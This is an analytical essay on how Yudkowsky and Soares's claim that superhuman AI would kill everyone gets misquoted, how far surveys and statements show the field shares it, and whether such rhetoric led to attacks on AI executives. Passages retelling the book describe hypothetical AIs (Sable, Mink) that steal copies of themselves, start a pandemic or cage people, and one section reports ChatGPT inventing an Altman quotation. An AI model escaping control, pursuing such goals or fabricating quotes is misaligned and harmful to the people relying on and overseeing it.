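The exchange took place on Thursday, 30 March 2023. That is the date on the official transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), in which a reporter also calls 1 April "this Saturday". Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, written for the *Independent*, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* both wrongly place it on a Friday. Jean-Pierre closed by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may explain the mistake.

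| | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky in TIME, 29 March** | Somebody builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions | The most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die" |
| **Doocy's question, 30 March** | There is "not an indefinite pause on AI development" | "Literally everyone on Earth will die" |
| **Jean-Pierre's reply** | None mentioned | "There's a comprehensive process in place" |

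Doocy quoted six words exactly and paraphrased the condition. He left out "most likely", which turned a strong expectation into a certainty. Yudkowsky's condition was that somebody builds the machine, while Doocy's was that nobody intervenes. Doocy's version therefore adds the assumption that companies will build a superhuman AI if nobody stops them.

The rest of the article makes plain that Yudkowsky held that belief. Near the end he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", and his appeal to politicians about their own children assumed that business as usual would be fatal. Doocy's version therefore slightly misrepresented the sentence but was fair to the article, except that Yudkowsky wanted to stop large training runs, not all AI development. Doocy's condition was arguably better for a question to a government, since a government can try to arrange a pause.

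Doocy asked whether Jean-Pierre would agree that "that does not sound good". The room laughed, and she laughed too and complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy", he went on. "But is it?" She said that the administration had seen "the letter", meaning the open letter that Yudkowsky had refused to sign. Doocy then asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become "self-aware", but in Yudkowsky's argument an AI does not need to be self-aware to kill people.

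Under a copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts joke about an approaching comet. But Doocy's understatement was funny, and a transcript cannot show which people were laughing at the joke and which at the idea. Doocy left out "most likely", but that had little to do with the laughter, and he did include the condition.

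The claim was reported less accurately in the news. Asher moved the opening quotation mark back, so that the clause about an indefinite pause became part of what the expert had said. Strictly, that is a fabricated quotation, though a fairly harmless one, because Yudkowsky would have agreed with it. Asher also ran two of Jean-Pierre's phrases together to quote her as having a "comprehensive blueprint in place". The *Independent*'s headline had Doocy asking whether "AI development" itself means that everyone will die, which would include the development of harmless systems such as spam filters. Mediaite transcribed the question accurately, but its headline about the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse" included no condition. Neither article named Yudkowsky or mentioned TIME, so readers had no easy way to find out what the expert had written.

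### The title of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted the drawbacks of bluntness before their book came out in September 2025. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) complained about advisers who took its staff for "country bumpkins" in need of media training. It was willing to lose invitations in the short term to keep a reputation for straight talk, and it admitted that it was probably making some mistakes.

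*Book Review*, a blogger's sympathetic account of the book, changes the title's claim to "everyone (probably) dies" because the blogger thought it only probably true. This is close to Yudkowsky's own wording in TIME. The change makes death a probable result of building superintelligence rather than a certain one, but leaves the condition as it was. The blogger thought this weaker claim was enough to make building a superintelligence under present conditions "highly unwise".

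Others changed the condition, as Doocy had. The page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2026 podcast with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, calls the book "unequivocal" and begins its summary with "If we keep going down the path we're on". The authors do fear where that path leads, but their claim is narrower. The path could lead to a war or a pandemic, which would not make the book's claim any more or less true.

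Barnett and colleagues objected to the title from the other side of the debate. They wrote that the book comes closer than anything else to a standard case for doom, but that its title leads readers to expect evidence they think the book lacks. Their company wants to keep building AI, so they have a stake in whether the book is right. Their complaint is still reasonable, because the title has no "probably" in it.

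### The argument behind the title

Kraus sets out the argument in roughly four steps. First, engineers do not design a modern AI line by line, but use simple procedures to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. Second, training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the modest sense that a chess program "wants" to win and therefore protects its queen. Third, those goals will not be the ones its makers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. Finally, a superintelligence with alien goals would defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825.

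*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concentrates mostly on the third step. Astral Codex Ten retells the book's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users talking. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it forever. In the next, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills everyone. In later versions, it spends eternity on strings of nonsense that happen to trigger its sense of being chatted to, or develops a taste for angry partners. The book argues that the real outcome would probably be stranger than any of these, just as human desires are stranger than anyone would have guessed from how evolution works.

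Kraus thinks this leaves three questions open. One is whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. He argues that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He adds that people might use AI to help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system in between, capable enough to help but safe enough not to kill anyone.

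Kraus's second question is whether a hostile superintelligence would win. The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past, for instance with better security or with cheap AI systems that watch the powerful ones. There might also be billions of other capable AIs. The authors expect these to side with one another against people, but Kraus replies that even imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent that.

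The third question, what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence, affects whether the claim's condition is met. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation. Kraus thinks people would have been alarmed by then, and that each generation of AI might have helped make the next one safer. If so, somebody could build a superintelligence without using "anything remotely like" today's techniques and understanding, and the book's claim would be true but would not apply to it.

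The authors doubt that step-by-step progress on weaker systems would carry over to a superintelligence. They argue that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one able to kill everyone, so relying on those tests is like expecting a spacecraft to work near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus says they do not make clear why the break between the two situations should be so clean. If tests on weaker systems reveal little about a superintelligence, the authors cannot use bad results to support their claim, just as critics cannot use good results to refute it.

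Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, for the *Guardian*, raised Yudkowsky's record of predictions. The book lists disasters that people ignored, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl, and he answered with predicted disasters that never came, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That forecast failed by its deadline, but the book's claim has no deadline, and nothing can refute it outright until somebody builds a superintelligence. Shariatmadari did not think the record settled the question, though, because a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

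Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book for Astral Codex Ten and puts his own p(doom) below 25 percent, thought it focused on the wrong thing. He argued that most people ignore any speculative disaster that would force them to change everything, such as falling sperm counts or the death of insects. This habit has prevented many overreactions. When governments did act on the fear of overpopulation, they forcibly sterilised millions of people. But the same habit left Western countries unprepared for COVID. Alexander thought a convincing book would explain why AI should be an exception. He believed it should be, partly because people might not get a chance to react afterwards.

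### "Would" and "will"

The book's subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. In a profile of its two authors, WIRED said that "would" should be "will", and both men agreed that they expect to be killed by superhuman AI.

WIRED's edit fairly reports what they believe, since they hold the conditional claim and expect somebody to meet the condition. But it summarizes the book poorly, because the book argues for keeping the condition from being met. Changing "would" to "will" conveys their pessimism but hides that there is still something to decide. It also makes the claim easier to dismiss, because a skeptic can reply that superintelligence is a long way off, which does not rebut the conditional claim.

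Samuel's article shows how easily a writer can move from the conditional claim to an unconditional one. She first states the claim correctly, as what a superintelligence would do. Then she reports that Soares objected to the word "risk" because he is so sure "that we're going to die". Soares compared the situation to a car speeding towards a cliff, where the passengers shout at the driver to stop instead of discussing "gravity risk". Shouting makes sense only if the driver can still brake, so in his comparison the fall is certain only if the car doesn't stop.

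The same slip affects Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. Samuel gives it as the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That leaves at most half a percent for every way Roose might be spared, including the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If Kraus's version is right, a journalist who dropped the "if" would have barely changed the forecast Yudkowsky was making at the time.

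The condition makes more difference to Soares's figures. He told Samuel that his figure was "above 95 percent", but a year after the book came out, his figure for the next ten years was only more than 50 percent. He must therefore think it more likely than not that somebody will build a superintelligence within ten years. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the chance that nobody will, either because governments stop it or because it takes longer than the companies hope.

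## Whether the people quoted speak for the field

Even a careful quotation from Yudkowsky and Soares shows only what two men think. Most people who repeat their lines want to make a point about a larger group, but they seldom say whether they mean AI safety or AI research as a whole, most of which is about making systems work better. Yudkowsky could be typical of people in AI safety but unusual among AI researchers, or unusual in both groups.

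Four questions help to decide whether a speaker represents a movement.

- Does the speaker have standing in it, through an office or through influence on its members?
- Do most members agree with the statement?
- When members hear the statement, do they endorse it, reject it or keep quiet?
- Does the movement ask for the same thing in its own proposals?

Whether someone has standing to speak for a group and whether the group shares their view are separate questions. A union's elected leader has standing even when she gives a speech that most members dislike, and a member with no office may say what most members think. The answers can also change from one statement to the next. Yudkowsky has said that AI could kill everyone, that a superintelligence built with present methods almost certainly would, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Many people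 accept that extinction is possible but reject his near-certainty, and some share his near-certainty but dislike the airstrike proposal.

### Yudkowsky's standing

Yudkowsky holds no office that entitles him to speak for anyone outside his institute, but he has been very influential. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile newsletter essay, lists evidence of his influence. The accusation in its title has no bearing on how many people share his views about AI, but the evidence does matter. Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel when they needed money to start DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of Yudkowsky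 under a message about asking "some of the leading AI experts" whether humanity was in danger.

Yudkowsky's influence doesn't mean that people in the field agree with him, though. Altman was crediting him with hastening what Yudkowsky most wants to prevent. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon expressed a similarly mixed view in an exchange that Gyges reproduces. He said that people in AI don't take Yudkowsky and Soares very seriously, then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said he takes him quite seriously himself.

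Gyges goes further and argues that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle, because people who got their ideas from him play down his influence. Some probably do. But if denying his influence counts as evidence of it, Gyges could dismiss anyone in the field who disowned the airstrike sentence. A fairer test is to ask people in the field what they believe, preferably without mentioning Yudkowsky.

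### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It added four venues in 2023 and surveyed researchers from the same six again in December 2024, but did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026.

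The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer should therefore include the chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines, as well as the chance of extinction.

| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers reached** | 4,271 | 18,459 | 19,874 |
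| **Replies** | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%) |
| **Median answer to the main question** | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean answer** | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The 2023 median and mean come from 1,321 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with a poll of an audience at Harvard. The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian report by Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

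The rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent overstates how much concern grew. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a small share of answers change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In December 2024 the share was 51 percent of 1,489 answers across three versions of the question. The response rate had also fallen by a third, so the two samples may differ in ways nobody has measured.

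The spread of estimates is more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1 percent or less, half were 10 percent or more, and a quarter were 25 percent or more, with the highest reaching 100. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything. Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded, sponsored his post, but the figures don't depend on that. A newspaper that presents Yudkowsky as the voice of AI research badly misrepresents the quarter of researchers who answered 1 percent or less. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, puts the risk at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Presenting him as the voice of the field would be almost as misleading, because half of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more.

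Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the wording of the survey's question promotes the idea of an existential threat. Other researchers object that the question treats people who build AI as if they had privileged knowledge of its future. People who fear AI may also be more likely to respond to the survey.

The group's director, Katja Grace, answered this last worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. About 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page, so few people quit over the extinction questions. She also looked separately at people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and their median was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's.

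That is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey as evidence about the danger. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as the rest, the answer may not depend much on expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She values them because they disprove the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

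Researchers also worry more about other harms from AI than about extinction. In the December 2024 round, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Researchers can have these priorities and still think extinction is quite possible.

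Two newer surveys ask about catastrophe instead of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses would count as catastrophic, though either is far short of human extinction. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, and the danger they named most often for the next ten years was people misusing AI.

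### What people in AI safety answer

Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that AI researchers are the wrong comparison, because most have not studied the problem. People in AI safety have studied it, and they are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

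That figure isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky's, usually given as above 95 percent, because his assumes somebody builds a superintelligence and theirs includes the chance that nobody does. A summit attendee who agreed with Yudkowsky's 95 percent would arrive at 25 percent overall only if she thought there was about a one-in-four chance of anybody building superintelligence this century. The same people put an even chance on AGI by 2033. Superintelligence could take much longer than AGI, but few people who expect AGI so soon would give it such poor odds over the following 67 years. So the typical leader in AI safety seems to disagree with Yudkowsky about the danger itself as well as the timing.

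An older survey of 44 people, *existential risk from ai survey results*, showed the same division. One commenter correctly predicted that MIRI staff would give much higher answers than anyone else. The commenter was surprised by how worried the group was overall, since its results ranked around fourth highest among some fifteen earlier estimates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which recruited AI experts and superforecasters instead of AI safety staff, the 95th percentile estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered zero. Yudkowsky is an outlier in each of these groups, though he would be much less of one in a summit room.

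These samples have problems too. People who attend a summit on existential risk are more worried than people who don't, and the results include only attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly. This selection effect can be large. In the Harvard poll, taken before a public event on the subject, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, roughly three times the researchers' mean, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

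People outside Yudkowsky's circle also believe his argument. After an admirer of the essay by Barnett and colleagues reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said such attacks on the book were needed because so many people in that community thought Yudkowsky and Soares were right. The participant added that if this impression was mistaken, more members should say they disagreed, because an outsider could hardly avoid forming it. Another reader thought the book's discussion of alien preferences was a distraction, since humans already have clashing preferences and a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too. This reader reached a similar worry without the book's central argument, so refuting the book would not have answered it.

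A critic can fairly quote Yudkowsky as the extreme end of AI safety. A Bloomberg analysis, which Insider.gr carries in Greek, does so when it calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most extreme form of a warning that experts inside and outside the industry have been giving for years.

### The companies' own staff

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. In the same thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints, he said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate the alarm inside the companies, and the famous extreme statements are closer to ordinary opinion there than they look.

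The surveys can't settle whether the people quoted speak for the field. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. Other evidence comes from people who chose to speak. Zeteo's article collects warnings from nine experts, so it naturally leaves out anyone who is calm. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported in Czech that Palisade admitted the group was unrepresentative. Palisade had found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were over-represented. Even in this group the estimates varied widely. Geoffrey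 Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high.

Journalists sometimes presented one person's view as a group's, and others changed the outcome a person had warned about. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate of more than 10 percent to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", though the article itself makes clear that it was Evan Hubinger's alone. In Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is a different outcome from the extinction in the headline, as Christiano's own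 estimates show.

### What the field asks for

Signed statements are better evidence of endorsement than surveys in one respect, because people put their names to the exact words. But the wording has to be acceptable to many people.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts more than 350 AI experts and public figures among the signatories, including Altman. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so a person who puts the risk at 1 percent can sign it, and so can a person who puts it at 99. It is good evidence that concern about extinction reaches well beyond Yudkowsky's circle, but no evidence that the signatories share his certainty.

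The superintelligence statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 makes a much stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, although he had said that year that he saw no chance of stopping AI development. The demand is close to Yudkowsky's central one, so critics can no longer dismiss a ban on superintelligence as one man's view. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, the statement sets conditions for ending the ban and does not mention large training runs or the use of force.

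In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". It is about the speed of development, a more modest subject than a prohibition. But it carries more weight than letters from outsiders because the signatories work for the companies whose speed is in question. It is also the best available support for Coxon, though wanting a different pace is compatible with many views about extinction. By September the idea had support from industry leaders, with Dario Amodei calling for a slower pace and Altman agreeing. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that this was not enough because the companies could stop unilaterally and were exaggerating how much the problem was one of coordination.

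Researchers overall are more divided. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent. By October 2026, nearly 40 percent of the 103 people in the Cybernews sample wanted to slow down the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy. The two polls don't measure a trend, because their questions differ and the Cybernews sample is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the same poll, also reports that 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

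Neither the extinction statement nor the superintelligence statement mentions an airstrike. Yudkowsky would answer that a ban is useless without enforcement, so anyone who signs a call for one has accepted force, whether or not they say so. A critic may fairly ask the signatories what they would do about a country that ignored the ban. But until they answer, the critic can't attribute Yudkowsky's answer to them, because they could prefer sanctions, export controls on chips, or sabotage of the kind Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. That proposal shows that Yudkowsky is not alone in considering an attack on a datacenter. Hendrycks directs the organisation behind the extinction statement, but the people who signed it in 2023 were not endorsing a strategy paper from 2025.

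Reactions to the airstrike sentence were mixed from the start. Some effective altruists called the plan insane, others defended it, and nobody seems to have polled the field about it. It is most fairly described as one prominent man's proposal, which some members backed but which isn't in either of the field's two most widely signed demands. A critic can hold Yudkowsky and his defenders responsible for it, but not the 350 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement as a group.

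### "Half of AI researchers"

People who warn about AI also quote selectively. One of their most effective claims, that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction, comes from the 2022 survey.

In that survey, a randomly chosen group of 149 people answered the main question, about AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5 percent. Another 162 answered a narrower version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means about 81 people, out of 738 who replied and 4,271 who received the survey.

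The small number is less of a problem than it looks. Grace explains in the *FAQ* that AI Impacts deliberately shows most questions to only some of its respondents so that it can ask more questions. Because those respondents are chosen at random, 162 people can represent all 738 with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Critics who say that most respondents skipped the question are wrong, because most never saw it.

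Choosing which question to quote does more harm. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the two medians can't both be right. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the narrower risk came out "weirdly more" likely than the general one. An advocate who used only the 10 percent was picking the higher of two answers to nearly the same question, which is quote-mining applied to survey results.

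The line has a second possible source, which is more favourable to the advocates. AI Impacts also asked about the long-run effect of machines that surpass humans, and the worst outcome listed was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5 percent, and 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, but extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome.

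The wording became even less accurate as people repeated it. In an online discussion of the survey, one writer reported "more than 10%" where AI Impacts had "at least 10%", which matters because so many people answered exactly 10%. The writer also described the result as a median of 10%. A commenter who worked out the numbers of respondents said that his objection was "purely to the corrupted quotation". The writer crossed out the mistake and added the correction in full, a quicker fix than most misquotations of Yudkowsky have received.

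A version of the line has been true since September 2026. In the December 2024 round, 51 percent of 1,489 people put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. An advocate who says "about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey" and includes disempowerment as well as extinction is now quoting fairly.

Many people still leave disempowerment out when they describe the outcome. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State public affairs channel TVW that the median view among researchers AI Impacts had surveyed was roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). He reported the median correctly, but it covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The chance of extinction alone could be much lower. In Christiano's breakdown of his own estimates, only half of the chance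 of an AI takeover came from takeovers that killed most people, and even those might not kill everyone. AI Impacts did not ask its respondents to divide their answers this way, so nobody knows how much of their 10 percent is extinction.

Scher was more careful about MIRI's own view. He said that if people built superintelligent AI with current methods and current understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong", which keeps both of the book's conditions and is milder than its title. He also cited the researchers' figure of 10 percent instead of Yudkowsky's 95 percent or Soares's estimate. That makes sense on television, where a number from hundreds of strangers is more persuasive than a higher one from a colleague. Using it also amounts to conceding that MIRI's figures do not represent the field.

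### Altman's end of the world

Advocates like to quote Sam Altman because he is on the other side. He sells AI, so his warnings look like admissions against his own interest. Such admissions don't have to represent a movement, but their value depends on whether he meant them and still believes them.

In 2015 Altman said that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Quoted alone, this sounds as bleak as Yudkowsky's writing. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* also quotes the next sentence, "But in the meantime, there will be great companies created with serious machine learning", which makes the first sound like a dark joke. The hedges "probably", "most likely" and "sort of" also suggest a joke, since they are hard to combine into a serious estimate. Leaving out the second sentence is therefore a cut-off qualification, in the terms used for the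 engineer and her bridge, because it changes the tone of the remark, though not its literal content.

Reading the remark as a joke has limits, however. Gizmodo's writer quoted all of it and still took it seriously, asking how anyone could hear this from a powerful person and simply accept it. Altman also addressed the subject in earnest later, signing the extinction statement and writing in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". These statements are better evidence of his view than a line from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. They are also milder, because in them he says that disaster could happen and that people should work to prevent it, but not that it probably will happen. An advocate can use them to show that the head of OpenAI takes the danger seriously without the risk of quoting a joke.

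Sam Altman's "lights-out" line, which Weiss-Blatt turned into a nickname for him, comes from a StrictlyVC interview in which he was describing "the bad case".

While preparing the same article, Gizmodo's writer asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, whether Altman had talked about rogue AI or the end of the world on Joe Rogan's podcast. ChatGPT answered that Altman had never been on the podcast, though he had appeared in October 2023. When the writer corrected it, it produced three quotations, including "This could go really, really wrong… like lights-out wrong." The writer couldn't find that one in YouTube's transcript of the episode and concluded that ChatGPT had garbled the StrictlyVC remark.

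This quotation is fabricated and attributed to the wrong interview, but it misleads less than Altman's real 2015 remark does when quoted without its second half. "Could go" presents disaster as a possibility, as "the bad case" did, while "lead to the end of the world", without the joke that followed, makes him appear to predict disaster.

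## The claim that the quoted statements lead to violence

Critics who accept that Yudkowsky speaks for only part of AI safety can still argue that his words are dangerous, because a single listener could act on them. This argument rests mostly on two cases since late 2025. Both involved men who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, but there is little evidence about what led either of them from that fear to threats or violence.

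### Kirchner and Moreno-Gama

Sam Kirchner helped found Stop AI, a small protest group that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and professed nonviolence. In November 2025 its members announced that he had assaulted one of them for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. They expelled him and warned the police because they feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. Kirchner then disappeared.

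A headline about airstrikes is unlikely to have given him the idea. He had been campaigning about the risk of extinction alongside people who knew the arguments well. His colleagues described a quarrel over money and said he had given up on peaceful methods, and they didn't blame anything he had read.

Authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an exterior gate, and that less than an hour later he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026).

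The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house was carrying a document about AI. It warned of "our impending extinction", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), and told Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself", Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors say it also urged others to continue the man's "work" against other named targets, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

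On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges over the explosive and an unregistered firearm, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and accused prosecutors of trying to curry favour with Altman. Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* that by July Ward was saying he had been in acute psychosis. His diagnosis would have let the defence ask for treatment instead of prosecution, but it was not doing so then. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

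Police have also considered whether he had help. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, they were trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if she did help him, he was not simply a lone man in a crisis.

The quoted parts of the document show what Moreno-Gama believed but not who convinced him. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had heard that the campaign groups Stop AI and Pause AI both explicitly rejected his open interest in violence, but this is hearsay. Ward says Moreno-Gama had been publicly advocating peaceful measures. Both accounts may be true, since he could have campaigned peacefully in public and asked about violence elsewhere.

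### Who blamed the rhetoric

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded to the attack by complaining of irresponsible conversation about AI. He did not cite a particular statement, so nobody can check his claim.

Weiss-Blatt blamed rhetoric about existential risk for radicalising Moreno-Gama. This charge applies to anyone who says AI could cause human extinction. If talk of extinction is enough to radicalise someone, then the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is as suspect as Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes, and Altman, who signed that statement, is among those responsible. The charge would be the same if Yudkowsky were quoted more accurately or had used softer words.

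According to SFist, Altman wrote after the attack that a negative profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week might have played a role. He was guessing too, but if he was right, ordinary journalism about a powerful man did more to provoke the attack than a three-year-old magazine article about datacenters.

The essay *The "Rational" Conclusion* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that an attack would not work, and notes that this is different from saying violence is wrong. On this view, a person who carefully follows the logic of the belief could arrive at violence without anybody telling him to.

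### From extinction to a firebomb

To get from a fear of AI to an attack on an executive, a person needs roughly four beliefs.

1. If the companies carry on, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Hurting a few people would be justified if it saved everyone else.
3. Votes, protests and treaties will not stop the companies in time.
4. An attack would make extinction less likely.

Yudkowsky has made the first claim for years. He came close to making the third in his "death with dignity" post, though he has since become more hopeful about governments. Many people accept something like the second in other settings, such as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to set off a bomb.

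The argument works even if the first belief is far from certain. About eight billion people are alive, so an attack that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, whether the chance started at 99 percent or at 10. Critics who blame only the near-certainty of people like Yudkowsky are therefore blaming the wrong premise. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" would support the argument just as well, and so would the much lower estimates of many people whose views have not raised concern.

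Yudkowsky disputes the fourth belief. He argues that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet from whoever built it, so a ban has to work everywhere. If datacenters were legal only in Iceland, Iceland could still produce the machine that kills everyone. An attack in San Francisco would leave datacenters elsewhere running.

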